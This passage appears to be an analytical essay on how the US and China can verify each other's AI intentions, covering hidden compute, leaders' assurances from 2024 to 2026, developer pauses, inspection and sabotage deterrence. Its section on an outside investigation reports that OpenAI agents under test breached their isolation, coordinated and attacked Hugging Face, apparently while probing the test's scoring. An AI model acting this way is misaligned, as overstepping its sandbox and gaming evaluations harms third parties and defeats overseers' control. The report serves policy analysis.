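In a passage quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, the scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. The reader argues that China could still gain from the deal because it would slow the United States down. This is a fair objection to using the chance of victory to measure the temptation to cheat. A government might also keep a small covert project as insurance against cheating by the other side.

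The estimates also don't show whether China wants such a project. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve many industries and services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, outsiders should start with a lower estimate of how likely China is to have a secret project to build it. But he was describing national programmes that China has made public, and a covert project would not appear among them.

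### Why computing power is only a loose guide to capability

Even a perfect count of hidden chips would leave wide uncertainty about how capable the models trained on them could be, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an early 2024 estimate that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 in 2024.

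Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic improvement soon outweighs uncertainty about the number of chips. If algorithms improve twofold a year, a hidden site that keeps the same 10,000 H100s can do after three years what would have taken 80,000 chips at the start. At threefold a year the figure is 270,000, and at fivefold it is 1.25 million. An inspector who knew the exact number of chips would still be unsure of the site's effective computing power by a factor of about 16.

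The site would not necessarily catch up with the leaders, who can also use better algorithms and have far more chips. Its progress matters more if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a particular weapon. A site too small to reach that level this year might reach it in three years with the same hardware, while still far behind the best models.

A site with 5,000 H800 chips would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, but it could have done the 2.788 million chip-hours of training reported for DeepSeek's V3 in about 23 days. V3 used older methods and is well behind the best models of 2026.

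Comparing countries also shows the risk of inferring capability from computing power. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, so China had roughly 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which supports strict export controls, also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Yet CAISI's tests in May 2026 put DeepSeek V4 only about eight months behind, a much smaller gap than would be expected if capability rose in proportion to computing power.

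The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, some may have copied American models, and a country's total does not show how many chips its best developer can use at once. Estimates of computing power are most useful for ruling things out. If outsiders were confident that a rival had no more than 5,000 hidden chips, they could rule out a secret training run on the scale of this year's largest American ones, but not a modified copy of a published model, which needs far fewer chips.

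## American and Chinese assurances about AI, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can count chips to help estimate the most a rival could be building, but to judge what its leaders intend, they depend largely on what those leaders say. Between November 2024 and November 2026 the American and Chinese governments reached three understandings about AI, none of which has an inspection system. The 1972 convention on biological weapons also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

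### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that they "affirmed" the need for humans to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

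Because both governments published the sentence, neither can easily deny having agreed to it. According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed that military AI needs "prudent and responsible" development, but the Chinese readout has no such line. Readouts are selective summaries, so Xi may well have said something of the kind. But anyone who read only the American text would think China had publicly endorsed a broader statement than it had.

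GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes an agreement that humans would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons. The published sentence is weaker, because it only affirms the need for human control and doesn't commit either side to building or dismantling anything. It also leaves open how much a machine may do before the human decides. For example, a leader with a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning of an attack would still formally make the decision.

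An outsider could discover a breach only by learning how the other side's nuclear command works, perhaps from a defector, a stolen document or an intercepted exercise. The lack of such a discovery is therefore almost no evidence of compliance. Both governments probably do comply, because few leaders would want to give up this decision, but that was also true before Lima. According to GZERO Media, the agreement followed months of reported resistance. The delay suggests that somebody thought the words might be binding, although the two sides could have been bargaining over something else.

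### One dialogue with two names

In May 2026, after Donald Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The White House announced more details on 25 September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington. Its fact sheet described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the governments to tell each other about incidents. Stan (2026) quotes the fact sheet in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and notes that it did not define an incident.

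The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own term. The name itself matters little, but it is a small test of how accurately American officials report what China has accepted.

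The governments also want different things from the talks. Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Their differences extend beyond AI. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that each government meant something different by "stability".

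Outsiders can check whether the officials meet, though a meeting shows only that they are still talking. The incident channel is harder to check. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said how serious an incident must be or what each side must tell the other. A government that kept quiet about a runaway AI agent could claim that the incident was not serious enough to report, and the other side might never learn of it.

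Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". If an AI agent running in one country attacked computers in the other, the first government could call to say that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the call alone would not show that it was an accident. The call would be more informative if the caller also sent the agent's activity records or helped to shut the agent down.

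### What Bessent said in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

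These promises differ a great deal. A drone may not choose a target by itself if a human must take part in any military decision, but it could choose all its targets if a human must take part only in launching a major operation. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who approves a list of 500 targets without reading it.

According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. In Xinhua's official Chinese account, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the same remark in English. The remark is consistent with Bessent's account, but it would be equally consistent with the presidents never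 having discussed weapons. Trump told NBC that they agreed on at least minimal limits for AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

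The leaders did put another promise about weapons in writing that day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports a joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That declaration's omission of AI suggests the understanding on AI was looser than Bessent made it sound. He presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. But if he had invented it altogether, Beijing might have publicly contradicted him, so Xi and Trump probably did say something similar.

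| Promise | American record | Chinese record | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Written readout | Written readout in nearly the same words | A defector, a stolen document or an intercepted exercise |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Written fact sheet | Spokesman's confirmation of the dialogue, under another name | A missed meeting, or an unreported incident that came out another way |
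| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Xi's general remark about human control of AI | Very little without an agreed definition |

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions humans must make. This could happen gradually, even while an officer still approved every strike. Engineers who captured a drone might find that its software chose targets, which would breach the strict version of the promise, but they would learn nothing about who had launched the operation.

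### How the assurances look from Beijing

Chinese analysts have their own reasons to doubt American promises. Biden made the Lima statement shortly before leaving office, and they could not know whether his successor would feel bound by it. Xi complained at the same meeting that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another".

American officials have also tied their talk of safety to staying ahead of China. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent said in May that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". In November he said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely. Bessent was probably trying to reassure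 Americans that the talks were not a concession, but a Chinese official could conclude that safety was a pretext for holding China back.

The chip rules do not breach any of the three understandings. They are still better evidence of American intentions than the friendly statements, because American companies lose business under the rules. They show that Washington wants to stay ahead, which is compatible with a sincere wish to avoid accidents.

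Chinese analysts have one advantage, which is that American companies publish a great deal about their models and their employees talk to journalists. This gives outsiders a fair chance of hearing about a commercial project, but much less chance of hearing about a classified military one.

### Developers' pauses and their measurements of themselves

American AI companies made several announcements in 2026 that would matter to a rival if they were true. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after a further incident, it said it would pause training of its most capable models and much other work with them until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

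An announced pause is a self-report that outsiders can't check by watching a data centre, because the chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training the paused model, training a different one or running models for customers. A cancelled release is easier to observe, but the company may have stopped working on the model or may be using it internally, where outsiders can't test it. A suspicious Chinese analyst could therefore take a shelved model as a sign that the American lead was larger than it looked.

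There are still good reasons to believe OpenAI. Delaying a product costs it money, and many employees would know if the pause were false. An American company also has much less power to keep its staff quiet than a Soviet official, who could send a dissenting colleague to prison. The announcements are therefore better evidence than a government's promise about a secret programme, though they don't show how much work continued under another name.

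Companies also measure how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure depends on how Anthropic divides its research into pieces and what it counts as leading one. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. If the definition and the rating method stayed the same, the rise is more informative than the 26%, since a constant bias would affect both months.

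OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That detail deserves more weight than the label, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent something that makes its achievement look smaller.

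The companies have mixed incentives. High figures attract investors and customers, and they support Anthropic's argument that the industry should slow down, but they may also bring regulation. For a rival government, high figures are a warning that the leading companies may soon improve their models much faster, but the government can't easily tell how much of the warning is advertising.

### A late report and an outside investigation

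A company can also give false information without meaning to. OpenAI's incident involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government in September. If someone had asked the company in July whether there had been such an incident, it could have sincerely said no.

A late report through the incident channel is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose, for illustration, that honest governments report 60% of serious incidents late, because they or their companies notice them late, and that deceitful governments report 90% late. A late report is then 1.5 times as likely from a deceitful government as from an honest one, so an outsider who thought deceit 20% likely should raise that estimate to about 27%. A rival that treated every delay as proof of concealment would often accuse honest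 partners, who would then have less reason to report at all.

The delay between discovery and notification is more informative than the delay before discovery, because after discovery the company knows what it has to report. It may still spend some of that time finding out what happened.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents, which were being tested on their hacking skills, had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had raised the attack through an incident channel on 17 July, Washington might have passed on a denial from OpenAI that was sincere but false.

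METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face could have learned from its own records that someone had broken in, but little about why. The agents' messages were much better evidence of the motive.

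METR still depended on OpenAI for the records, and it began its work after the incident. If OpenAI had withheld something, METR might not have noticed, although Hugging Face's account of the attack offered some check. The investigation covered only one incident, so it is little help in judging whether OpenAI has had others.

### How inspection can weaken the inspected side

Governments could learn much more about each other if they admitted inspectors, but inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. One of their cases is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help the Americans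 find and kill him.

A simple calculation shows when an agreement is possible. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. A state gains *G* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *L* if they catch it, so it will comply if

*t* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose that the harm from exposed secrets grows in proportion to *t* and reaches *E* when inspectors see everything. If the agreement is worth *S* to the state, it will accept inspection only if

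*t* < *S* / *E*

With *G* = 3, *L* = 2, *S* = 2 and *E* = 4, inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching a cheat, but the state will tolerate no more than 50%. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions, even though both sides would gain from an agreement they both kept. If better methods cut *E* to 2.5, the state will tolerate up to 80%, so any chance of detection between 60% and 80% would satisfy both conditions.

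*E* may be especially large for AI. Someone with full access to a model could copy it, whereas an inspector who examined a Soviet missile couldn't take it away. Reading the training code to confirm that a run is permitted would also reveal the methods that make the developer competitive. Even a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets.

Embedded evaluators might reduce the harm. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. The evaluators could read confidential records but publish only conclusions, such as whether a company had paused a training run. A rival would get the answer it needed without seeing the code. The evaluators could also check how Anthropic decides that Claude has led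 a piece of work.

But the rival would have to trust the evaluators. Beijing has little reason to believe an American organisation that American companies have invited in, so an international agreement would probably need a joint team or one from third countries. Evaluators inside a company also wouldn't see secret government projects, undeclared sites or what an army does with a model after delivery. The present commitment doesn't cover any Chinese developer. Even complete access doesn't guarantee quick discovery, since OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare access in its own operations.

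Governments can begin by sharing less sensitive information. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Describing a test reveals much less than handing over the model, but it also proves much less, because the other side can't see whether the developer ran the test or what the result was.

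### How much lead is enough to slow down

Amodei argues that democracies' ability to slow AI development is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If they slowed by more than that lead, he says, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to leave time for safety work.

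On this argument, the estimate of the lead determines the policy. If American companies worked at half their usual speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a lead of eight months, CAISI's estimate in May 2026, would last 16 months. A lead of three months, the bottom of the CNAS range, would last six. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

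Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, replied to Amodei in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently tested months behind over the past year, yet people kept saying China was catching up or winning. She concludes that the fear is mostly psychological and benchmark results will not remove it.

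She traces much of it to evidence about other things. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1960 when they estimated the number of Soviet missiles from what the factories could produce.

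Qian is right that more measurements cannot satisfy someone who has never said what lead would be enough. Amodei's argument would be easier to test if he gave a figure for that lead. But some of the fear is about secret models, which the tests cannot cover, and a planner could reasonably allow some margin for them. The margin should depend on how many chips a secret project could have, and Washington could say in advance what evidence would let it reduce that margin. Amodei's commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors is another reason to ask him for the figure, though it does not make his argument wrong.

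### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a policy that depends even more on outside estimates. They argue that a state close to building an AI that could dominate other states should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by physical attack on its data centres, and that no state would try if it knew the attempt would fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that something like it already exists.

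Such a threat works only if states can see when a rival is getting close. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects among the hard problems of deterrence, and recommend "transparency into datacenters" and clear warnings about what would provoke an attack. In the Cold War, each side could see a nuclear attack as missiles in flight, but a government trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to act on an estimate of how capable an unfinished model was. Estimates of released models already differ by several months.

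The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If a government thinks that letting a rival succeed would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever it puts the danger above 10%. With evidence this poor, it could easily put the danger that high by mistake. It also can't attack a site it hasn't found, so the threat would work better against large, visible projects than against small, hidden ones.

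Transparency would reduce these errors, but the information that reassures a rival about a data centre also helps it plan an attack, a trade-off described by Coe and Vaynman. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but might also make a government more willing to order one.

The threat of sabotage would also change what developers and governments want to say about themselves. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles because he expected to gain from looking strong. A state that was close to a breakthrough and feared sabotage would do better to look weak, and a company that announced how much of its research was now led by AI might make its own data centres a target. Rivals would then have to work out whether modest figures reflected slow progress or fear of attack.
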